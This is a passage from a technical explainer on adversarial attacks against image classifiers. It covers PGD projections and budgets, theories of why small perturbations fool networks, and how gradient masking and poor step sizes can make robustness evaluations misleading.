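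All three steps discard the gradient's length and keep only its direction or signs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) explains that these steps are used in practice because gradients at the source input are typically too small for efficient progress. With an untargeted cross-entropy loss, the gradient is small when the classifier is confident. A sign step moves a pixel as far for a tiny gradient as for a large one, but if rounding has made the gradient exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move.

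The L1 step changes one pixel value at a time, which is slow for an image with thousands of them, and an attack can get stuck if it keeps choosing a pixel that is already at 0 or 1. Maini and colleagues excluded such pixels and spread each step equally over the top 5 to 20 coordinates, with the number drawn at random.

Croce and Hein (2021) give a better justification for spreading the step across pixels in *Mind the Box*. When pixel values must also stay within their allowed range, the steepest L1 step pushes the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next one, until the budget runs out. In the toy classifier with an L1 budget of 0.6, x₂ falls by 0.5 to zero and the remaining 0.1 goes to x₁, which gives s = 0.3. For random images and a budget of ε, Croce and Hein calculate that this step changes more than 2ε values on average, or more than 24 when ε = 12. Changing so few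 values at a time would still be slow, so their attack starts by changing a fifth of all the values and changes fewer in later steps.

### Returning to the norm ball

The projection replaces the proposed point with the nearest allowed point, measured by straight-line distance even if the budget uses another norm.

For L∞, the attack finds the nearest allowed point by clipping each component of δ to the range [−ε, ε]. For L2, if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂, which keeps its direction. In the toy classifier with an L2 budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.2, the second step proposes (0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4 and lies exactly on the boundary between the labels. Rescaling gives (0.18, −0.24), where s = −0.5. This is the best perturbation within the budget, so the attack fails, although a budget of 0.3 was enough under L∞.

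For L1, neither clipping nor rescaling gives the nearest point. The right operation subtracts the same amount η from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than η to zero. To find η when the perturbation lies outside the ball:

1. Sort the absolute changes from largest to smallest, γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … ≥ γₙ.
2. For each j, compute ηⱼ = (γ₁ + … + γⱼ − ε)/j. This is the amount to subtract if only the j largest changes survive.
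3. Take the largest j for which γⱼ is still greater than ηⱼ, and use its ηⱼ as η.

For example, if the perturbation is (0.6, −0.3, 0.05) and the budget is 0.5, the three candidate thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15. The second change is larger in size than its threshold (0.3 > 0.2), but the third is smaller (0.05 < 0.15). So η = 0.2, and the projection returns (0.4, −0.1, 0), whose absolute values add up to 0.5. The projection tends to set small changes to zero, which is one reason why L1 attacks alter few pixels.

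### The ball and the pixel box together

The result must also stay in the pixel box. For L∞ the two constraints combine easily, because each gives every pixel its own interval. For a pixel with source value 0.9 and a budget of 0.3, the ball allows values from 0.6 to 1.2 and the box allows values from 0 to 1, so together they allow 0.6 to 1. The two intervals always overlap because both contain the source value, so clipping to one and then the other, in either order, gives the same result as clipping to their overlap.

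Under L2 the pixels share a budget, so cutting one of them changes how much the others may use. Suppose that the source input is (0.9, 0.1), the budget is 0.5 and a step proposes the perturbation (0.6, 0.8). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the edge of the box. The table gives the outcomes for L2, and for L1 with the same numbers:

| Method | L2: result | L2: distance from the proposal | L1: result | L1: distance from the proposal |
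|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.640 | (0.1, 0.35) | 0.673 |
| Box, then ball | (0.062, 0.496) | 0.618 | (0, 0.5) | 0.671 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.490) | 0.588 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.640 |

All the results satisfy both constraints. Clipping to the box only moves pixels toward their source values, so it can't move a perturbation out of the ball, and shrinking a perturbation can't move a pixel out of the box. But neither order finds the nearest allowed point. Projecting onto the ball first and then clipping leaves the L2 perturbation with a size of only 0.41, which is smaller than the ball allows. If we clip to the box first, the rescaling also shrinks the change to the first pixel, which was already within its limit. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, recommend clipping to the box first for L2, but claim only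 that this finds an allowed point.

An exact L2 projection divides the whole proposal by a common factor, clips the result to the box and adjusts the factor until the size is ε. In the example the factor is about 1.63. An exact L1 projection works the same way, but subtracts a common amount from the size of each coordinate instead of dividing. Croce and Hein show that finding this amount takes essentially no longer than projecting onto the ball alone. They also prove that projecting onto the ball and then the box never uses more of the L1 budget than the exact projection, and often uses less, so the attack cannot reach part of the allowed set. Two earlier L1 attacks, one of them by Maini and colleagues, projected in this way, and switching to the exact projection made them stronger in almost every test.

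Projecting after every step also matters. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) adds a limit on each pixel value to the usual L1 budget. Enforcing this limit inside the loop gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbation. An attack that meets the limit at each step can compensate for the change it loses at one pixel by changing others. With limits of at most 32/255, attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success across 18 combinations of attack method and ordinary network.

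PGD needs a projection that is quick to compute. Liang and colleagues note that most other measures of perturbation size, including those that imitate human perception, have no formula for the nearest allowed point. They use a general solver for constrained problems instead.

### Two loose uses of the name

Optimising an input without a constraint, as in the digit grid of *Input Optimization*, is plain gradient descent on the pixels and can end anywhere. PGD differs in that it can only return an image within ε of the source input.

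The second loose use concerns the step. "Gradient descent" normally means moving against the gradient by an amount proportional to it, and Liang and colleagues write PGD this way. But Mądry and colleagues, like most people who attack classifiers under L∞, use the sign of the gradient. They say they do this because it makes the step size easier to choose. Stepping along the sign is steepest descent under L∞, which *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) also derives for general optimisation. Maini and colleagues call the whole method *projected steepest descent*.

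If one pixel has a gradient of 0.001 and another has a gradient of 1, an ordinary gradient step moves the second a thousand times as far as the first, while a sign step moves both equally. An ordinary step also shrinks as the loss flattens out near an optimum, but a sign step with a fixed α stays the same size and can keep overshooting. If the best change to a pixel is 0.13 and α is 0.1, the change goes from 0 to 0.1 and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.1 until the attack ends.

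### Customary budgets

Results are comparable only if the attacks have the same budget, and a few values have become customary. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein give 8/255 as the standard for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, and use 12 for L1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, so simple arithmetic shows what each budget permits:

| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Change if spread evenly over all values | Largest change to a single value |
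|---|---|---|
| L∞: 8/255 | 8 levels out of 255 | 8 levels |
| L2: 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 127.5 levels |
| L1: 12 | 1 level | All 255 levels, for 12 values at once |

Of the three budgets, L∞ allows by far the most change when the change is spread faintly across the whole image. A perturbation that uses all of the L∞ budget has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The other two budgets allow large local changes that L∞ rules out.

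The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and Maini and colleagues added budgets of 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1. MNIST allows a much larger L∞ budget because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, its pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read a digit after a considerable change. Mądry and colleagues point out that with an L∞ budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the label.

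A fixed budget is a uniform prior over the ball, since all perturbations inside it are equally acceptable and those outside are unacceptable. On CIFAR-10, the attack can change every pixel value by 8 levels but cannot change even one by 9.

### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues wanted a defence with a definite guarantee, so they started from the min-max problem of adversarial training. If the worst loss in the ball of allowed perturbations is small enough, no perturbation in it can change the label. But a deep network's loss has many separate peaks in the ball, and PGD may stop at a low one.

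They tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, without outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss fell in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

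From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained against PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. The experiment compares PGD runs only with each other, so it shows that the result hardly depends on the starting point. A comparison with the true maximum would be stronger evidence.

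The resulting networks were a great advance at the time. An ordinary MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained networks did much better:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, strongest version tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |

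The strongest version of the attack used 100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 training attack took 7 steps of 2 levels each, so a pixel could move at most 14 levels and could not quite cross its 16-level interval from one edge to the other. Training against FGSM alone gave the networks no resistance to PGD at these budgets, because they learned to recognise only the narrow range of perturbations that a single step produces.

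Later tests by Maini and colleagues suggest a limit to the conjecture. They trained an MNIST network against L∞ PGD and attacked it under L2 with a budget of 2.0. PGD reduced accuracy to 68.8%, and DDN, the strongest of the other gradient attacks, reduced it to 63.9%. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's decisions, reduced it to 18.2%. The gradient attacks roughly agreed, as conjectured, but they all missed perturbations that the Boundary Attack found.

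The 2017 figures are out of date. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested three CIFAR-10 networks from a public benchmark against PGD with up to 1,000 steps. At the same budget as in 2017, the networks kept between 59% and 62% accuracy.

### Stopping when the steps repeat

Doldo and colleagues calculate that testing a classifier on the ImageNet test set with a limit of 1,000 steps takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the whole training set. Most of those passes go to images on which the attack fails. On the images it does fool, PGD typically needs only two or three steps, even against robust classifiers, but a few images need hundreds. Liang and colleagues found a similar spread with Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, so no single limit suits every image.

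Doldo and colleagues stop the attack early when it enters a cycle, which often happens when it takes sign steps with a fixed α. Typically the perturbation is at the edge of the ball, the gradient pushes it outwards, and the projection returns it to a point it has already visited. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next step depends only on the current point, so once a perturbation recurs exactly, all the steps after it will recur too. None of the points in the cycle changed the label the first time, so stopping doesn't miss a successful perturbation.

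Their version starts at δ = 0, uses α = ε/4 and stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation. It stops as soon as the label changes or a fingerprint recurs. They tested it on 12 robust classifiers with a limit of 1,000 steps:

| Dataset | Classifiers | L∞ budget | Reduction in the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 4/255 | 42% to 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 1.7% to 96.2% |
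| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | 46% to 96.4% |

Robust accuracy was the same with and without cycle detection for every classifier. The step counts imply that ordinary PGD in this comparison also stopped at the first success, so the reduction in steps comes from cycle detection alone. Several widely used software libraries don't check for success during the run, so the reduction would be larger for them.

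The benefit varies because some classifiers rarely produce short cycles. For two of the CIFAR-100 networks, at least half of the images that withstood the attack went through all 1,000 steps without a repeat, and the saving was under 2%. For the other two, the median number of steps was below 40. Running time usually fell by about as much as the number of steps, although on one CIFAR-10 network 46% fewer steps reduced running time by only 35%.

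The attack can also use the saved steps for new random starts. With a limit of 500 steps per image on the CIFAR networks, this lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. This small drop is consistent with the narrow spread of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw. On their robust MNIST network, however, going from one start to 20 lowered the accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%, so the value of restarting depends on the network.

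## Why is a small perturbation enough?

PGD can change an ordinary network's prediction for a CIFAR-10 image without moving any pixel value by more than 8 levels, while random noise of the same size rarely does. We therefore need to explain both why such a small change is enough and why its direction matters so much.

### Thousands of changes that add up

For a linear score w·x + b, as in the toy classifier, the best use of an L∞ budget of ε is a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights. It changes the score by

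ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With random signs, most of these contributions cancel, and the typical change is only ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²). If all d weights have the same size m, the aligned change is εmd and the typical random change is εm√d, so the aligned perturbation is √d times as effective. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this factor is about 55. With ε = 8/255, the aligned change is about 96m and the random one about 1.7m. Unequal weights reduce the factor, to about 44 if they follow a normal distribution.

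Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. An image with 8 bits per pixel cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. A linear classifier still does, because it adds up the changes across all the pixels. They argue that deep networks have the same weakness because designers choose nearly linear components to make the networks easier to train.

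Their experiments support this for ordinary networks. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, a single sign step of 0.1 raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. When they moved a digit steadily along the sign direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets.

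The direction of the perturbation also mattered in training. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate under attack roughly unchanged, at 86% to 90%, while training on sign-step examples reduced it to 17.9%. Using an ensemble of twelve networks with different random seeds hardly helped, since attacking the whole ensemble still produced a 91.1% error rate.

Linearity might also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a classifier with no hidden layers both misclassified an example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored points, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain every shared error.

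### What the dimension count leaves out

The factor of √d explains why random noise is weak, but not why a small aligned perturbation is enough. Suppose a classifier labels an image bright if its average pixel value exceeds 0.5. An image with an average of 0.3 needs a change of 0.2 in every pixel to reach the threshold, whether it has a hundred pixels or a million. The distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, so this distance is small only if the weights are large in directions that contribute little to the margin on real images.

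According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Tanay and Griffin gave several arguments in 2016 that linearity is not a sufficient explanation. They proposed instead that the decision boundary tilts, so it lies close to the data along directions where the data vary little.

A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose that images with one label have x₁ = 0.2, images with the other have x₁ = 0.8, and x₂ stays between 0.49 and 0.51 for both. The score x₁ − 0.5 separates them, with the boundary 0.3 away from every image. The score (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5) also labels every image correctly, because the x₂ term changes the score by at most 0.1, so the two classifiers have the same accuracy on real images. But the second score's weight vector has a length of about 10, which puts its boundary only 0.03 away from an image with x₂ = 0.5.

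A related proposal is that networks are reliable on the surface that real images lie close to and brittle elsewhere. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that this can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on that surface too. Linearity also poorly describes networks trained only on single-step adversarial examples, which resist one sign step but fail against PGD.

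### Theorems about random networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that small perturbations suffice. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

Here k is the number of hidden units, each weight vector wₗ is random with length close to 1, each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is a fixed nonlinear function. The sign of f is the label, and the input has length √d. The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability:

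- The output f(x) has a size of about 1, because the random terms largely cancel.
- The gradient of f with respect to the input also has a length of about 1.
- The gradient barely changes over distances much smaller than √d.

A single gradient step of roughly constant length therefore changes the sign of f. Up to a constant factor, the step's size relative to the input is 1/√d, or about 1.8% for d = 3,072. The linear explanation is now rigorous for these networks because their near-linearity has been proved rather than assumed.

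For a smooth ψ, the theorem requires the number of hidden units, k, to grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, k must be at least of order d log² d and well below exp(d^0.24). Bubeck and colleagues leave open the exponentially wide case and, for ReLU, a narrow range around k = d. In their experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the output's sign for all 10,000 samples once d and k exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers did the same at larger sizes.

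An earlier theorem by Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, covers deeper networks with random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a width that shrinks sharply from each layer to the next. For any non-zero input x, gradient descent with sufficiently small steps changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that in two-layer networks with a wider choice of ψ, the relative size of the perturbation tends to zero.

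None of these theorems applies to a trained network. A random network's output is close to zero everywhere because its terms cancel, whereas training increases the margin on real images. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with the images scaled to length 28. They found an adversarial example within a few units of most of the 1,000 images they tested, but their theorem does not predict this result.

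*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) shows that if all the training data lie in a linear subspace, standard gradient methods produce two-layer networks with large gradients orthogonal to it. A likely reason is that each training step adds multiples of the inputs to the first-layer weight vectors, so any part of the random initial weights that is orthogonal to every input doesn't change. Smaller initial weights or an L2 penalty on the weights made the networks more robust in those directions. This is one way a boundary can end up tilted, although photographs don't lie exactly in a linear subspace.

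### The geometry of high-dimensional space

The geometric argument doesn't depend on the network. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d = 3,072 dimensions. Any one coordinate of a random point is typically only 1/√d, or 1.8%, of the radius. So if the classifier's boundary is the equator, 95% of the points on one side are within a distance of about 3.5% of the radius from the boundary. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

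*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the argument in terms of the error set, the points that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose this set covers 1% of the sphere. Among all sets of that size, a cap around a pole stays farthest from the other points, and its edge is 4.2% of the radius from the equator. So whatever shape the error set has, at least half of all points lie within that distance of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 8.6% of the radius.

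Daniely and Schacham credit Fawzi and colleagues with results of this kind for the sphere, the ball and the cube, and Shafahi and colleagues with an extension to data from certain generative models. These results apply to every classifier, so they would also apply to human vision. Daniely and Schacham see this as a limitation, since adversarial examples are of interest because they do not fool people.

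The geometric argument depends on the assumed data distribution. If each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, a classifier can keep its boundary far from nearly all the data in any number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that real data may be closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere, and concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks and finds an effect of dimension in experiments, but also finds that real cases violate key assumptions of the theory.

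The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially made slightly more errors on unmodified digits than an ordinary network, but withstood far larger perturbations. Ordinary networks are therefore well below whatever limit geometry sets on robustness for this dataset, so that limit can't be why they fail.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even after an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

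A change to the two-pixel example shows why a classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose x₁ has class averages of 0.2 and 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and x₂ has class averages of 0.49 and 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both vary independently and normally within each class, a classifier can reach 97.7% accuracy with either pixel alone and 99.8% with both. The most accurate classifier weights each pixel by the difference in its averages divided by its variance, so x₂ gets 30 times the weight of x₁. For an input at one class average, moving x₂ just over 0.02 toward the other average flips the label, while the same change in x₁ would hardly matter. The tilt is no longer an accident, because removing it would lower accuracy.

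To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image and choose a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns each class a target.
2. Use a fixed-budget attack on an ordinary network to make it return the target label. The image still looks like its original class.
3. Store the modified image with the target label.
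4. Train a new network on these pairs alone, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the perturbations may also have added a little visible information about the target. The fixed rule for assigning targets largely excludes this explanation, because if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible features will call real dogs cats and lose accuracy on the test. The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real images of the target class.

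In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to build images that mainly retain the features that network relies on. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way were substantially robust. The same training on images built from an ordinary network gave almost no robustness, so the difference came from the data.

The theory also predicts which attacks will transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

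These results show that non-robust features can cause adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not rely on non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind.

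### Features that share directions

More recent work studies the network's internal representations. A layer may represent a feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in its activation space. If it represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then partly activates others, an unwanted effect called interference.

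A small perturbation can change the predicted label when a network has fewer hidden units than classes. Suppose four inputs x₁ to x₄ hold the evidence for four classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A network with two hidden units can store x₁ − x₃ in one and x₂ − x₄ in the other, and use these values and their negatives as the four class scores. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), classes 1 and 2 score 0.6 and 0.5, so the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising x₃ to 0.15 lowers the score of class 1 to 0.45, and the network now chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. With four hidden units, each class could have its own direction, and such a small change to x₃ would not affect the network's choice.

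Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on larger versions of this task. They derived the best L2 perturbation from the weights and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

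The superposition explanation also predicted when attacks would transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs forced nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then placed a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. They compared each successful attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the interference predicted from the output weights. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. The narrowest network was much less accurate on unmodified images, at 58.7% against 89.3%. Attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions, although interference explained little of their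 structure. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further and suggests that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Its toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer increased superposition and vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both.

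Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for unmodified images. Single-step examples activated only 128, so not every kind of attack comes with a large rise in active features.

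Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is distributed. With simple tasks and ample capacity, adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust. With harder tasks or less capacity, it reduced the number. ResNet18 on ImageNet may be one of the harder cases, which would make the two sets of measurements consistent. But the results rule out a general rule that robustness requires less superposition.

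Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. In a toy network with 20 dimensions, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The design made this result likely, because the attack budget was roughly 1 (10% of the average input length) and no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2. The network's task was to reconstruct its inputs, so "non-robust" here means weak rather than predictive of a label.

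### Predictions that separate the accounts

The result from the relabelled training set is a problem for any explanation based on geometry alone. If perturbations merely moved images across a nearby boundary, they would contain nothing useful about real images of the target class, and a network trained on them should do no better than guessing. The experiment doesn't distinguish between non-robust features and superposition as explanations, though. Gorton and Lewis argue that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features, and a new network could learn from these too.

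If interference causes the vulnerability, giving every feature its own direction should remove it, whereas vulnerability caused by brittle but predictive patterns in the data should remain. The small examples show that either mechanism can cause vulnerability without the other. The two-pixel classifier has as many dimensions as features and is still vulnerable, while the four-class network is vulnerable even though a wider network could solve the same task robustly.

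Stevinson and colleagues' test with one dimension per class doesn't settle the question, because their synthetic data contained no predictive feature that a small perturbation could reverse without changing the correct label. A more decisive experiment would put known brittle features into the data and vary the network's width independently. This is harder in image networks, because widening the last layer doesn't remove any superposition in earlier layers.

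## What does it show when the attack fails?

If an attack changes the label within the budget, the classifier is vulnerable at that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the modified image. A failed attack does not prove that the classifier is robust there, because an attack with more steps may succeed. On the toy classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3, for example, PGD with steps of 0.2 fails after one step and succeeds after two.

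The same applies to robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Doldo and colleagues note that checking every perturbation is computationally intractable in general, so researchers report the share of images on which a particular attack failed. That figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

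Combining attacks can lower the upper limit on robust accuracy further. Suppose a classifier gets every unmodified image right, and two attacks each fool it on 40% of the images, with half of those images in common. Measured with either attack alone, its robust accuracy is 60%. Together, the attacks fool it on 60% of the images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

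A vulnerable classifier can have input gradients that are useless to an attacker. This is gradient masking, and defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated by working with the logits, was an early case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or numerical errors make the derivative wrong.
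- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random choices, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long chain of calculations, and the derivative of the whole chain becomes extremely small or extremely large.

Suppose the toy classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Small changes to the source input (0.5, 0.5) then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But the classifier is no safer, because (0.8, 0.2) is unaffected by rounding and still gets the target label. Athalye and colleagues handle such cases with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which keeps the rounding when computing the output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Here the attack can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, and PGD succeeds in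 two steps as before.

Against random defences, attackers average the gradient over many random choices, a method known as Expectation over Transformation. If a pixel's gradient varies normally with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, a single gradient has the right sign only 63% of the time, but an average of ten has it 85% of the time. An evaluator can detect this randomness by computing the gradient twice at the same image and comparing the results. For defences with long chains of calculations, the attack searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the chain leaves the resulting images unchanged. The attack then does not have to differentiate through the chain.

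Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that masking has misled an attack:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one, which has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Random sampling inside the norm ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
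- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.

They caution that these signs may not identify every case, so a classifier that shows none of them could still have masked gradients.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof, although one proposed its method for detecting adversarial examples rather than as a defence. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the original papers.

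| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. In the original evaluation of the adversarially trained version, adversarial examples made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%, which was already a warning sign. Its final accuracy was 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

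The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to zero by averaging the gradients over random choices, even though they counted the attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what had been claimed. A count from one conference can't show how common the problem is in general, but a larger evaluation two years later found many more defences whose accuracy under attack had been overestimated.

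### Step sizes, losses and starting points

PGD can also fail when the gradients are usable. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many failures to the common defaults of a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

In one set of tests on four robust networks, fixed-step PGD with momentum ran for 1,000 steps, and the loss tended to level off too low with all seven step sizes tested. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Better guides are when the best loss stops improving and whether another step size improves it further.

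Their alternative, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which under L∞ can move a pixel from one edge of its interval to the other. Combine each move with part of the previous one.
2. At set checkpoints, halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then.
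3. After halving the step, return to the best point found so far.

The user chooses only the total number of steps. For a run of 100, the rule places checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and then makes smaller adjustments. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels. If it halves at every checkpoint, it is a quarter of a level after step 87.

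The choice of loss can matter even more. When the correct label's probability rounds to 1, the gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy loss is zero. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly and 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so it seemed almost immune to the attack. But nearly every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing all its logits by a constant, which cannot change any predicted label, made the cross-entropy attack far more effective. An evaluator can detect this problem by counting the zeros in the gradient or by rescaling the logits and repeating the attack.

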